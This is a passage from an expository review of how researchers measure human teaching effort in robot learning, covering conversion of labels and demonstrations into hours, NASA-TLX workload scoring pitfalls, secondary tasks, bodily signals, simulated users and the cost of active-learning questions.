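A study of RootPainter, another segmentation tool, instead held the time equal while two people either corrected the program's mistakes or labelled images in full. Measurements based on the results matched the reference slightly better after corrections, with an *R*² of 0.80 against 0.75 (1 would be a perfect match), but the difference was not statistically significant. As Sporring points out, this shows neither that corrections are better nor that the two methods are equally good.

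### Converting labels and demonstrations into hours

A budget in hours requires a conversion when one method uses demonstrations and another uses preferences. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, provided one in a study of nine video games. Their program learned from demonstrations by an expert player, from choices between pairs of clips lasting 1.7 seconds, or from both. They assumed that a person can label 750 pairs an hour and that demonstrations run at 15 recorded steps a second:

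human hours = labels / 750 + demonstration steps / (15 × 3,600)

At this rate, each label takes 4.8 seconds, so the largest set, 6,800 labels, takes about nine hours. The demonstrations took much less time. The five for *Montezuma's Revenge* had 17,949 steps, or about 20 minutes of play, about as long as labeling 250 pairs takes.

The researchers then plotted each game's score against these hours. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. In *Q\*bert*, a program with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels (roughly three hours of human time by the formula) did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations (roughly nine hours). In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the program made no progress from preferences alone, so it did not match the score reached with demonstrations at any number of hours plotted.

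The curves also show where more effort does not help. In *Enduro*, the expert played rather poorly, and demonstrations made the result worse. In *Beamrider* without demonstrations, scores peaked with a small number of labels and fell as more were added. Reporting a single ratio, or results at a single budget, would not have shown that pattern.

However, the hours are partly hypothetical, because in most of the experiments a program chose between the clips according to the true game score, without mistakes or fatigue. People who did the labelling made mistakes in 5 to 10 per cent of cases. Their labels led to clearly worse results in three games and better ones only in *Beamrider*. One reason was that people had their own ideas of good play. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they marked down clips in which the character died, which the game itself does not penalise, and the system learned to play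 passively.

The formula also treats all hours as equal. It counts an hour of play by a professional game tester the same as an hour of clicking by a contractor with no special training, and it leaves out the tester's years of practice. It counts every label as 4.8 seconds, however hard the choice is. In the experiments with people, new clips arrived about every six hours, so the nine hours of labelling were spread over about 40 sessions and ten days. The nine-hour total may understate the effort of a person who had to be available on that schedule.

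### Robot success against collection cost

Recent robotics papers often look for cheaper substitutes for teleoperation, so human time is a natural basis for comparison. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) film people doing a task with their own hands. Their system, RoboTryOn, turns the footage into video of a robot doing the same task and works out the movements the robot would need to make. They varied the amount of human video and found that training on the converted videos matched training on teleoperated demonstrations alone at about a third of the collection cost.

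Comparing equal numbers of recordings would not have shown this saving. On four tasks with 50 recordings of each kind, the converted videos alone led to a success rate of 57 per cent on one robot, compared with 47 per cent for teleoperation. On another robot, the rates were 61 per cent for the converted videos and 70 per cent for teleoperation.

The system that converts the videos had learned from teleoperated demonstrations, so the saving applies to teaching new tasks to a robot that already has such data. It would be smaller for a laboratory starting without any.

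Other papers report collection speed separately from the robot's results. *TouchBridge* (2026) trained robots on either 60 demonstrations derived from human movements or 60 teleoperated ones. The success rate was 72.5 per cent with the human-derived demonstrations and 77.5 per cent with the teleoperated ones. The human-derived demonstrations were substantially faster to collect, so a comparison at equal collection time would have been more favourable to them and might have put them ahead.

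Measured teaching speed also depends on which minutes researchers count. *TypeTele* (2025) had ten people each record 20 successful demonstrations per task, and measured both the total time, including failed attempts, and the average length of a successful demonstration. The average length alone would make a system look fast even if half the attempts failed. *DexDirect* (2026) instead compared how many successful demonstrations people could record in a fixed time, alongside the workload. Both measures describe how productive the teacher is, but a robot may still learn less from demonstrations that are quick to record.

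Plotting results against human time is less useful when robots keep improving by themselves. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used up to 96 robots and plotted success against the number in training. After initial teaching by people, its method learned from the robots' own successful attempts, with no further demonstrations or corrections. A plot against correction time would show all of this later improvement as a vertical line. The fleet's ROHE would keep rising for as long as it ran, even if the robots stopped improving, because the reward would accumulate while the human time stayed the same.

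### Choosing questions by information per second

Researchers can also use a ratio of benefit to effort while teaching is still going on. A learner that chooses its own questions can estimate how much it expects to find out from each one and divide that by the expected cost:

score of a question = expected information / expected cost

Using information theory, we can calculate the numerator as the learner's uncertainty about how the teacher will answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew exactly what the teacher wanted. Some uncertainty would remain because people do not always answer consistently. The result is in bits, and a choice between two options provides at most one bit. This is why Ibarz and colleagues estimate that preferences convey only a few hundred bits per hour.

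Suppose one question is expected to provide 1 bit of information and take 12 seconds to answer, and another is expected to provide 0.6 bits and take 4 seconds. A learner designed to ask as few questions as possible would choose the first, but the second provides more information for the teacher's time, at 0.15 bits per second against 0.08.

The better question can change if teacher effort includes the interruption. If the teacher also needs 5 seconds to stop what they are doing and look at the screen, the second question still yields slightly more information per second. If they need 10 seconds, the first question yields more, at about 0.045 bits per second against 0.043. An effort measure that leaves out this time will lead the learner to ask too many small questions.

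Sporring's review includes CEREALS, a method for labelling images, as an example of selecting questions with the teacher's effort in mind. Any such method has to estimate how long a person will need to answer a question and how much the learner will find out. Both estimates can be wrong, partly because the time needed varies with the question's difficulty. Earlier researchers had chosen clips by how uncertain their program was about them, but Ibarz and colleagues found that this worked no better than choosing at random and slowed down the training. Information about the teacher's wishes is also useful only if it changes what the robot does, and a question may resolve uncertainty about a situation that the robot will never meet.

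### Teaching efficacy and efficiency

Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, use a ratio to score the teacher instead of the teaching method. They start from *B*, the set of situations the robot should be able to handle, and *R*, the set it can handle after teaching. Teaching efficacy, ε, is the share of *B* that the robot has mastered, and teaching efficiency, η, is efficacy divided by the number of demonstrations, *m*:

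ε = |*R* ∩ *B*| / |*B*|

η = ε / *m*

The vertical bars mean the number of situations in a set. If a robot can pick up plants from 80 of the 100 positions in a tray after five demonstrations, its teacher's efficacy is 80 per cent and their efficiency is 16 per cent per demonstration. What the robot can do outside the tray doesn't affect either score.

In the first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics guided a small robot arm through a flat maze by hand. The robot had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in a starting area, which the researchers represented with 140 points. Each participant taught the robot under three conditions: without feedback, with a picture after each demonstration that showed in green and red which points the robot could now reach the goal from, and with the same picture plus rules for choosing the next demonstration.

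Median efficiency was 7.6 per cent without feedback, 13.4 per cent with the picture and 14 per cent with the picture and rules. The picture made teaching about 1.8 times as efficient, an increase of roughly 80 per cent. The paper describes this as an improvement of about 180 per cent, but that figure is the ratio of the scores. Without the picture, people tended to stop too soon, and only seven of the 30 taught the robot reasonably well, whereas all of them came close to full efficacy with it. The rules added no significant benefit.

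The second experiment took place at a plant nursery, where 36 people taught a full-sized robot arm to remove plants from a tray with 100 positions. There were four groups of nine, and each person had three sessions of up to 15 minutes. The first group got no feedback during teaching. For the second group, the robot repeated the task it had just seen. The third group could ask the robot to try any plant they chose. For the fourth group, the robot attempted the four corners and the centre of the tray after every demonstration.

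This last group had an average efficiency of 23.5 per cent, compared with 12.8 to 15.3 per cent for the others. The reported improvement of about 169 per cent is again a ratio, of about 1.7 to 1, so the actual increase was about 69 per cent. Repeating the last demonstration hardly helped, since it did not show people how the robot would cope with other positions. People who chose their own tests also did not do significantly better than those without feedback, apparently because they did not know which tests would be informative.

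But the most efficient teachers also left the largest part of the task untaught. Over 27 sessions, their robots had 827 positions that they had not seen and could not handle, or about 31 per tray, compared with 485 to 619 in each of the other groups, or 18 to 23 per tray. The most efficient teachers gave few demonstrations, and nearly all of these were useful. Only six demonstrations added little or nothing to what the robot could do, compared with 39 to 54 in the other groups.

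Efficiency per demonstration also leaves out the time people spent watching. Each attempt by the robot took about 25 seconds, so watching five attempts after every demonstration took around two minutes. A 15-minute session allowed seven rounds at most, even if the demonstrations had taken no time. Sena and Howard suggest that participants in this group may have run out of time, or stopped because they thought the robot had already seen enough.

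## Workload: questionnaires, secondary tasks and bodily signals

Input counts, time and force do not measure how taxing the teaching was, so researchers measure workload separately. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, describes workload as the burden on a person of doing what a task requires. Hart helped create NASA-TLX, the standard workload questionnaire.

### Why a clock cannot measure workload

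People can feel different amounts of time pressure in sessions of equal length. In *RoboBlockly Studio* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026), 32 high school students wrote simple programs for a robot in two 30-minute sessions. An AI tutor gave hints in both, but the students could run their programs on a real robot in only one. They rated the time pressure at 10.0 with the robot and 13.7 without it. These students were programming the robot rather than teaching it by example, but measuring only the length of a teaching session would miss the same kind of difference.

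Hart notes that watching for rare events may impose a very high workload because it is so boring, even though the person appears to be doing little. A teacher who supervises a robot that seldom fails does this kind of work.

Workload can also be high when results are good. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which people noticed that a task had become harder and put in more effort to keep up their performance. Two teachers might therefore record equally good demonstrations in the same time but with quite different amounts of effort.

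Researchers do not agree on how to define workload. Babaei and colleagues cite a review that found 68 definitions of mental workload. Some refer to the demands of the task and others to the effort a person makes. If a beginner and an expert each give a robot the same forty corrections, their workload is the same when defined by the task's demands, but the beginner's is probably higher when defined by effort.

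### How NASA-TLX works

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center developed the questionnaire in the 1980s, mainly to study pilots. Hart and Staveland drew on 16 experiments, from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulations, in which people had rated ten factors that might contribute to workload. The final version has six scales, which people usually mark from 0 to 100 in steps of five straight after a task.

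| Scale | What the person rates | From 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering, looking and searching | Low to high |
| Physical demand | Pushing, pulling, turning and controlling | Low to high |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure from the pace of the task | Low to high |
| Performance | How well they met the goals, and how satisfied they are | Good to poor |
| Effort | How hard they had to work, mentally and physically | Low to high |
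| Frustration | How insecure, discouraged, irritated or stressed they felt | Low to high |

In the original procedure, described in NASA's manual, each person also weights the scales. For each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the person chooses the one that contributed more to the workload of the task. A scale's weight is the number of times the person chose it, from 0 to 5. The researcher multiplies each rating by its weight, adds the results and divides by 15, which is the sum of the weights. The researcher can use one set of weights for several versions of the same task, but must collect a new set for a different kind of task.

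Suppose a teacher has just corrected the mug robot while visitors moved around the table. The teacher rates mental demand at 80, physical demand at 20, temporal demand at 60, performance at 30, effort at 70 and frustration at 40. In the pairs, the teacher chooses mental demand five times, effort four times, temporal demand three times, frustration twice, performance once and physical demand never. The weighted score is:

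(5 × 80 + 4 × 70 + 3 × 60 + 2 × 40 + 1 × 30 + 0 × 20) / 15 = 970 / 15 ≈ 64.7

Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and take the plain average of the six ratings, which they call raw TLX. In this example, raw TLX is 300 / 6 = 50.

Critics doubt that weighting the NASA-TLX scales is worth the trouble. Babaei and colleagues point out that a person who chooses consistently will give one scale a weight of zero, which removes it from the score, and can never give any scale more than a third of the total weight. The weights were intended partly to reduce differences between raters, but a later analysis attributed that reduction to averaging several scales, not to the weights. Hart counted 29 studies that compared the weighted version with the raw version, which omits the weights. The raw version was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, so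 Hart suggested that researchers could use either.

Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) defend the NASA-TLX weights in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, because the weights record which kinds of demand mattered to each person. They also used NASA-TLX to measure the workload of filling in NASA-TLX. The median time was 156 seconds for the seven people who did the full version and 81 seconds for the ten who did the raw one. People felt hardly any more time pressure with the full version, but their median frustration was 70, compared with 40 for the raw version. Showing all 15 pairs on a single page seemed to help, though only three people tried it.

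### The same ratings, different scores

The ratings of the teacher in the example can produce very different workload scores, depending on how a researcher combines them:

| Scoring | Score |
|---|---|
| Weighted, with mental demand mattering most | 64.7 |
| Weighted, with physical demand mattering most and effort least | 36.0 |
| Raw average of all six scales | 50.0 |
| Raw average without physical demand | 56.0 |
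| Average of mental demand and frustration only | 60.0 |
| Sum of all six scales | 300 |

Pahr and Di Bartolomeo found a gap of this kind in real data. The group that did the full version averaged 65.3 with the weights and 51.8 without them, and the group that did the raw version averaged 50. If one paper had reported the weighted figure and another the raw figure, readers would have seen a 15-point difference in workload, nearly all of it due to the scoring.

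NASA lets anyone use or change the questionnaire without permission, and many researchers change it. *Breaking Down the Barriers* (2024) reports that in robot teleoperation, some researchers add up the six ratings and others analyse each scale separately. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) used scales from 0 to 21 and reported an average of 7. This is equivalent to 33 out of 100, but a reader who expects scores out of 100 could mistake it for a negligible workload. For ThriftyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues used only mental demand and frustration, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

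Such changes do little harm when a study compares two methods with the same version, but they matter when readers compare studies. Dropping physical demand, for example, may seem sensible for people at a keyboard, but the score then cannot be compared with one from a study in which teachers moved a heavy robot arm. Hart doesn't object to adapting the scales if researchers first test the new version. The problem is that they often still call it NASA-TLX. It is safer to report an added question separately, as *Just Like This* (2026) did with one about tired arms and hands.

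### The scale that runs backwards

Five of the scales run from low to high, but the performance scale runs from good to bad, so a high number means that the person did badly. A high rating therefore adds to the workload score on every scale, but people tend to expect a high performance score to be good. NASA acknowledges in its instructions for participants that the order "has been confusing for some people". Pahr and Di Bartolomeo found that performance ratings varied widely, and suspect that the same confusion was the cause.

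Researchers can make the mistake too. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025), a study of robots that help people with dementia manage their medication, used scales from 1 for low to 10 for high. One item rated how successful the person had been, so a high number meant success. The published formula averages all six items without reversing this one. Unless the researchers reversed it elsewhere, a person who found the task effortless would get a workload of 16.7 out of 100 if they succeeded completely and zero if they failed.

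This error is worse than random noise because it counts against the more successful method. Suppose people rate two teaching methods at 40 on each of the other five scales, but rate their performance at 10 (good) with method A and 70 (poor) with method B. The correct raw scores are 35 for A and 45 for B. If the performance scale is scored backwards, they become 48.3 and 38.3, and B appears to be the easier method.

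It helps to label the ends of the scale clearly. *Just Like This* labelled them "perfect" and "failed", and Li and colleagues state that they did not reverse the scores. If a paper gives only a total, readers cannot check how the scale was scored.

### Whether the scales belong in one average

A single score makes it easier to choose between two designs, but it can hide why their scores differ. In Li and colleagues' study, the average raw score fell from 10.2 without the robot to 6.8 with it. Lower frustration accounted for almost half of that drop, while mental demand and performance did not differ significantly. A reader who saw only the overall score might conclude that the robot had made the programming less mentally demanding.

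Babaei and colleagues raise the more basic objection that NASA-TLX treats a person's capacity as a single pool, whereas later theories distinguish several. Drivers can listen to directions more easily than they can read them, because reading competes with watching the road. Similarly, a teacher may cope better with a robot that asks for help aloud than with one that shows the same request on a screen. According to the HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), a checklist for researchers in human-robot interaction, the original publication reported a test of validity but no test of whether the six items form a single scale.

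Hart replies that the six ratings often rise and fall together because they all measure some aspect of the same underlying thing. Hart also sees the separate scales as a strength, since they can help designers find the source of a problem. At least 40 of the 550 studies in Hart's review analysed the scales without computing a total. But a researcher who tests six scales separately is more likely to find a difference by chance and has to correct for it.

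Averages and percentages also require the steps on a scale to be equally large. Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that the steps are unequal and that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as actual workload rises. A fall in the rating from 80 to 40 therefore does not mean that a new teaching method has halved the workload.

The performance scale is also ambiguous for teachers. If a person demonstrates a task perfectly but the robot then fails, it is unclear whether they should rate their own demonstrations or the robot's result, and two people in the same study may decide differently.

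One newer alternative to NASA-TLX is the Multiple Resources Questionnaire, in which people rate 17 separate processes, such as short-term memory and hand movement. Babaei and colleagues compared the two in an experiment and found little evidence that they agreed or that either detected the differences that matter to designers. They recommend caution with NASA-TLX.

### Remembering a whole session

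People usually rate their workload once, after a session ends, although it varies during the session. Babaei and colleagues describe three quantities that this single rating might reflect: peak workload, average workload, and accumulated workload, which is the average multiplied by the session's duration.

Average, peak and accumulated workload can rank the same sessions differently. Suppose one teaching session lasts ten minutes at a steady workload of 60. Another lasts forty minutes at a workload of 30, except for one minute at 90 when the robot almost drops the mug. The short session has the higher average, 60 against 31.5, but the long one has the higher peak and more than twice the accumulated workload. It isn't clear how much each of the three influences the rating a teacher gives at the end.

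NASA's manual defends later ratings by citing two simulation studies, one with helicopters, in which ratings given after the task correlated highly with those given during it. But the participants watched a replay as they gave the later ratings. Participants in the ThriftyDAgger study relied more on memory, because they rated all four methods only after using every one. Researchers can instead take short ratings at intervals during the session, but this interrupts the teacher.

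### Rating against a private standard

Workload has no shared unit, so each person has to decide what a rating of 50 means. People may also interpret the question itself differently. *A Methodology to Assess the Human Factors Associated with Lunar Teleoperated Assembly* (2020) concluded that some items in its workload and awareness questionnaires could be interpreted in several ways.

The usual solution is a within-participant study, in which researchers compare each person's own ratings across methods. If someone rates every method harshly, the harshness largely cancels out. This works only if each person keeps the same standard. *Towards Intuitive HMI for UAV Control* (2023), a study of ways to control drones, describes "beta change", in which people re-anchor their ratings when the nature of the task changes, and gives it as the reason for leaving out the weights. But beta change could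 affect the ratings themselves just as much, for instance when a teacher switches from pushing a robot's arm to answering questions on a screen.

Hart adds that a rating can depend on what the person did just before, and that people stretch or shrink their use of the scale to fit the tasks in the study. Hart suggests giving people explicit experiences to anchor their ratings and controlling the order of the tasks. A study of teaching could let everyone try one very easy and one very hard example before they rate anything.

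A workload score has no absolute meaning. Hart knew of no point on the scale that would mark "too much" across different tasks, and thought researchers were a long way from finding one. Babaei and colleagues cite a review of 556 papers in which scores averaged 42, and another review in which they ranged from 6 to 89. In two of the samples, people who did nothing but wait scored 12.0 and 14.8.

### Secondary tasks

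Researchers can measure workload by giving the teacher a second task and scoring their performance on it, instead of asking for their opinion. The less attention teaching takes, the better they should do on the second task. The ThriftyDAgger user study used a card-matching game, which Hoque and colleagues chose to represent work that needs continuous focus, such as cooking or writing a paper.

With ThriftyDAgger, people found an average of 33.0 pairs, compared with 20.9 with LazyDAgger and 17.7 with SafeDAgger. The robots also completed the most ring threadings with ThriftyDAgger, 9.2, compared with 5.1 with LazyDAgger and 3.0 with SafeDAgger.

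HG-DAgger's users did not play, so the other three scores cannot show how it would have compared.

The game score is also an imperfect measure of spare attention. Participants played only when no robot needed help, so the score depends heavily on how much time the robots left free. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the average times and scores in the paper.

| Method | Pairs found | Seconds steering robots | Seconds left over | Pairs per minute left over |
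|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 33.0 | 365 | 260 | 7.6 |
| LazyDAgger | 20.9 | 415 | 194 | 6.5 |
| SafeDAgger | 17.7 | 448 | 165 | 6.4 |

ThriftyDAgger's users found more pairs in the game than LazyDAgger's, more because they had about a third more free time than because they played faster. SafeDAgger interrupted people more than twice as often as LazyDAgger, but its users found pairs at almost the same rate while playing. These averages come from only ten people and don't account for differences between them, so interruptions could still have slowed play modestly.

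Participants rated mental demand and frustration about the same with ThriftyDAgger as with LazyDAgger, and significantly lower with ThriftyDAgger than with HG-DAgger or SafeDAgger. But their game scores with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger differed by 12 pairs. Five-point ratings given from memory may have been too coarse to pick up a real difference in workload. Or the workload may have been similar, and people had more time to play.

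The second task can change the workload as well as measure it. Hoque and colleagues attribute some of the frustration with SafeDAgger to people's lack of progress in the game. In *Synthetic TLX*, Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) mention, as a general drawback of the method, that a second task can inflate the workload of the first.

A stricter design would have people do both jobs at the same time. For example, a teacher might press a pedal whenever a tone sounds. If they take 0.4 seconds to react when doing nothing else and 0.7 seconds while steering the robot, the extra 0.3 seconds indicates how much attention the steering takes. Reaction times to a tone could understate a mainly visual workload, because a teacher who is watching a robot closely may still hear the tone easily. A card game would compete with the watching directly. Researchers also need to check how well the person teaches,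 because people can react faster by neglecting the robot.

### Pupils, heart rate and brain activity

Bodily signals seem to offer a way to measure workload without asking teachers for their opinions or giving them an extra task. Pupils tend to widen when people think hard, and under mental strain the heart often beats faster and more regularly. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record changes in the brain's electrical activity. Researchers can record all of these signals continuously, so in principle they could detect the moment when the teacher tensed up as the robot moved a mug too close to the laptop.

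Many things besides workload change these signals. Pupils respond more strongly to light than to mental effort, so they shrink when a teacher looks from a dark workbench to a bright screen, just as they would if the task had become easier. Heart rate rises with physical exertion, caffeine and nervousness about being in a study. Blinks and movements of the jaw or head produce electrical activity that can mask the signal from the brain.

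Bodily signals are especially hard to interpret when comparing ways of teaching a robot, because some methods involve more movement than others. Moving the robot's arm by hand will raise a person's heart rate even if it takes little thought, whereas a joystick may demand intense concentration from someone who is sitting still. Constant lighting and a recording of each person at rest remove some of the interference, but not the effect of movement, which is part of the teaching method.

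Kuo and colleagues report no consensus on which signal is most reliable. The signals also do not reliably agree with ratings or with one another. Babaei and colleagues cite several studies in which different measures of workload diverged when a task became harder. Each measure may capture a different part of workload, or workload may be only a convenient name for several separate things. In either case, a change in pupil size cannot substitute for a change in NASA-TLX score.

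*Breaking Down the Barriers* mentions one teleoperation study that recorded EEG and used the NASA-TLX questionnaire to corroborate the results. Such work is relevant because teachers often record demonstrations by teleoperation. But if researchers trust a brain signal because it matches the questionnaire, they cannot then use that signal to settle doubts about the questionnaire.

### Forecasting workload with simulated users

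In Synthetic TLX, Kuo and colleagues propose using a language model to simulate a user and predict the NASA-TLX ratings that people would give. This method needs no participants at the time of measurement.

To test the idea, 162 people each did one of three tasks: drafting emails, shopping on a mock website, or solving a mystery by questioning a chatbot. Each person did a plain version of their task, a more complex version, and a version with a needless burden such as dense text or hidden labels. The model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then rated the same tasks under four kinds of instruction. Its ratings were closest to people's when it took on a human persona and did the task before rating it. The table gives the average totals for this arrangement, out of 600.

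| Task | Raters | Plain | More complex | Needless burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | People | 288 | 318 | 308 |
| Email | Model | 57 | 92 | 112 |
| Website | People | 122 | 158 | 201 |
| Website | Model | 119 | 185 | 150 |
| Chatbot | People | 277 | 345 | 314 |
| Chatbot | Model | 102 | 138 | 133 |

The model correctly predicted every time that the altered versions would be harder than the plain one, but it was much less reliable at ranking the two altered versions. For the website, people found the needless burden clearly worse, while the model predicted the opposite. The model also reversed the order for the emails, although the difference between people's ratings there was too small to be statistically significant. Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5 ranked the emails in the same reversed order.

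The correlation between the model's ratings and people's was highest in the chatbot task, at 0.83. But this figure combines all six scales and the different versions, so a model can score well partly by predicting that computer tasks involve little physical effort, which doesn't help anyone choose between two designs.

The model also gave totals that were far too low for the emails and the chatbot. Kuo and colleagues reduced such errors by adjusting the model's ratings to fit people's, but they fitted and tested the adjustment on the same data, and a new task would need its own human ratings. The simulated users' ratings also varied much less than real users' ratings. For the plain email task, the standard error (the uncertainty in the average) was 19.1 for people and 1.4 for the model, with the same number of ratings. A forecast with a small error margin may therefore still match people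 poorly.

Kuo and colleagues suggest using the forecasts to improve a design before recruiting anyone, not to replace studies with people. They advise caution when comparing two designs that differ in separate ways. A robotics laboratory could reasonably use the method to find needless work in a web page where people label video clips. It has much less reason to trust a forecast of whether demonstrations or preference queries are more tiring, because each is demanding in its own way and the model ranked such pairs unreliably. None of the three tasks involved moving a robot's arm or standing by in case the robot failed.

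## Why fewer questions can mean more work

In active learning, the learner chooses its own questions instead of taking whatever examples the teacher offers. A robot that already knows how to hold a mug can ask about the laptop instead, so it should need fewer answers to learn the same task. In *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019) say most research concludes that this also reduces the teacher's effort, a conclusion they dispute.

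Asking fewer questions guarantees less work only if every question takes the teacher the same effort. If a teacher answers *n* questions and question *i* takes effort *cᵢ*, the total effort is Σ *cᵢ*. If every question takes the same effort *c*, the total is *n* × *c*, and halving the number of questions halves the effort. But when effort varies, fewer questions can be more work. For example, ten questions that take 15 seconds each are more work than twenty that take 5 seconds each.

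### How long different questions take

*Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) timed three kinds of question. Eighteen people taught a humanoid robot, Simon, by moving its arm to pour cereal, add salt and pour a drink. After two demonstrations of each skill, the robot asked two scripted questions. For the cereal, it performed a motion and asked whether that was right. For the salt, it moved to a new starting position and asked for a demonstration from there. For the drink, it asked about one aspect of the task, such as whether it could pour from different heights. The totals below are sums of the two averages.

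| Question | Seconds to ask | Seconds to answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this motion right? | 14.1 | 3.3 | 17.4 |
| Can you show me from here? | 7.4 | 24.1 | 31.4 |
| Does this aspect matter? | 9.6 | 7.2 | 16.7 |

A demonstration took about seven times as long as a verdict on a motion, but less than twice as long when the time spent asking is included, because most of the time needed to judge a motion is spent watching it.

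Thirteen of the 18 people thought the question about one aspect was the smartest, while ten found judging a motion easiest, though the rankings for ease did not differ significantly. One person said that the question about the drink "actually made me think". Several people misunderstood it, and the experimenter had to repeat it. Without those cases, the average answer took 4.1 seconds instead of 7.2. Each kind of question was used with only one skill, so the skills may explain part of the difference in time.

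### Informative questions that nobody can answer

Questions of the same kind can also differ in difficulty. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) examines volume removal, a common way of choosing preference queries. This method favours pairs of behaviours for which the robot considers both answers equally likely. A robot learns nothing from an answer it could have predicted, but an answer may be unpredictable because the teacher can't tell the two options apart.

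Suppose a self-driving car has learned only that its owner likes to merge at between 20 and 30 miles an hour. Asking the owner to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 would halve that range, but hardly anyone could answer. Bıyık and colleagues proved that volume removal, a method for choosing questions, even gives its highest possible score to a question whose two options are identical.

They instead use the information measure that also appears in cost-weighted questioning:

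information = *H*(answer) − *H*(answer | what the teacher wants)

*H* measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the teacher's. A question scores well if the robot cannot predict the answer but the teacher can give it confidently.

For example, if the robot considers both answers equally likely, the first term is 1 bit. If the teacher would pick the option that suits them better 95 per cent of the time, the second term is 0.29 bits and the question provides 0.71 bits. If the options are so similar that the teacher would pick correctly only 80 per cent of the time, the second term is 0.72 bits and the question provides 0.28 bits. The robot would need about two and a half of the harder questions to learn as much as from one easier question, yet volume removal scores them equally. Even a question whose answer the robot can predict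 with 70 per cent confidence provides 0.88 bits if the teacher is certain of the answer.

The researchers tested both methods with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a task with a real robot arm. In each task, people answered 15 questions from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each question. They rated the questions chosen for information as significantly easier in all three tasks. In the simulated tasks, these questions also included significantly fewer pairs that people could not tell apart. Counting questions would not have shown this difference in effort, because people answered the same number from each method.

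However, "easy" has a narrow meaning in this formula. The second term comes from a model in which people choose more reliably when one option is much better than the other. The model leaves out how long people have to watch, how much they have to keep in mind and how tired they are.

Bıyık and colleagues account for such things by subtracting a penalty from the information each question provides. The penalty can reflect how long an answer takes or how many similar questions the teacher has already seen. The robot asks the question with the highest net value and stops when every remaining question has a negative net value. If the penalty is 0.2 bits per question, for instance, the robot stops once its best question would provide less than 0.2 bits.

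Someone still has to decide how many bits of information a minute of the teacher's time is worth. In the experiments, every question had the same penalty by default, which affects when the robot stops asking but not which question it asks.

### Waiting for the next question

Bıyık and colleagues also tested DemPref, a method that starts with demonstrations and then uses preference queries to refine what the robot has learned. Fifteen people taught a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. With the older method, they gave five demonstrations by steering the arm from a keyboard. With DemPref, they gave one and answered 15 preference queries.

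People thought that the robot did the task better after DemPref, and they preferred DemPref for future use. Yet they did not rate it as significantly easier (*p* = 0.297), although many had struggled to steer the arm and DemPref replaced four of the five demonstrations. With so few people, this result does not show that the two methods were equally easy, but it does not support the idea that easy inputs make teaching easy.

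Several participants blamed the wait. The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each query, or more than 11 minutes over 15 queries. Counting questions or timing people's answers leaves out this wait.

The questions may also have been a problem. DemPref chose them using volume removal in this study, and one participant found them tricky to understand. The study can't separate the effect of waiting from the effect of difficult questions. Waiting is at least partly an engineering problem. When comparing the two ways of choosing questions, the researchers generated 500,000 candidate questions in advance so that the robot could select them faster.

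### Changing the subject

A robot that always asks about whatever it is least sure of may jump from the tilt of a mug to where the plates belong and back to the mug, so the teacher has to recall a different part of the household each time. Racca and colleagues argue that such questions can slow teachers down or cause more mistakes, either of which makes the training worse. Mistakes can also cancel out the reduction in questions. If wrong answers to yes-or-no questions rose from 5 to 20 per cent, each answer would lose as much information as in the example above, and the robot would need more than twice as many answers.

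Racca and colleagues compared three strategies for asking questions with 26 people and a NAO, a small humanoid robot. The standard strategy asked about whatever the robot was most uncertain of. The second tried to keep the teacher's workload low by considering how the questions followed from one another. The third combined the two and offered a good compromise between how well the robot learned and the workload people experienced.

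*A User Study on Learning from Human Demonstration* (Packard and Ontañón, 2018) similarly suggests that many very short demonstrations can be harder to give than a single long one, because each request forces the teacher to switch context. It cites psychological research from 1995 in which switching between tasks made people slower and less accurate.

With their own method, SALT, the person takes over for longer stretches. They compared it with DAgger, the method that inspired SafeDAgger and its successors. Twenty people used both to teach a program a puzzle game, in which players fill in thermometers on a grid to match the numbers at its edges. With SALT, five small models, each trained on a random fifth of the data, predicted the next move. When the models disagreed, the person played until they agreed again. With DAgger, the person supplied a move at every step, but the program sometimes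 made a different one.

On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the mental effort at 2.75 for SALT and 4.65 for DAgger. Yet they trained SALT on an average of 12.7 puzzle boards and DAgger on only 7.7, so a count of boards would suggest that SALT took about two-thirds more effort. The participants decided when to stop. Fourteen of the 20 gave up on DAgger because they felt it wasn't learning, and four because they were frustrated. With SALT, the most common reason for stopping was boredom, which seven people gave. When teachers can stop whenever they like, more teaching may mean that they found it more bearable.

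The study does not isolate the effect of switching. DAgger required a move at every step, unlike SALT. SALT's program also learned faster, which may have improved its ratings. Packard and Ontañón suspect that the main problem with DAgger was how jarring it felt to make a move and then find the board in an unexpected state.

### Who decides when the robot asks

The timing of questions matters too. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), 24 people used coloured paper shapes to teach the robot Simon simple concepts, such as "house", which was any pink triangle above any square. Each person taught in four modes. Simon asked no questions in the first mode and one after every example in the second. In the third, it asked only when the teacher's latest example had taught it nothing new or few useful examples remained. In the fourth, it asked only when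 the teacher invited a question.

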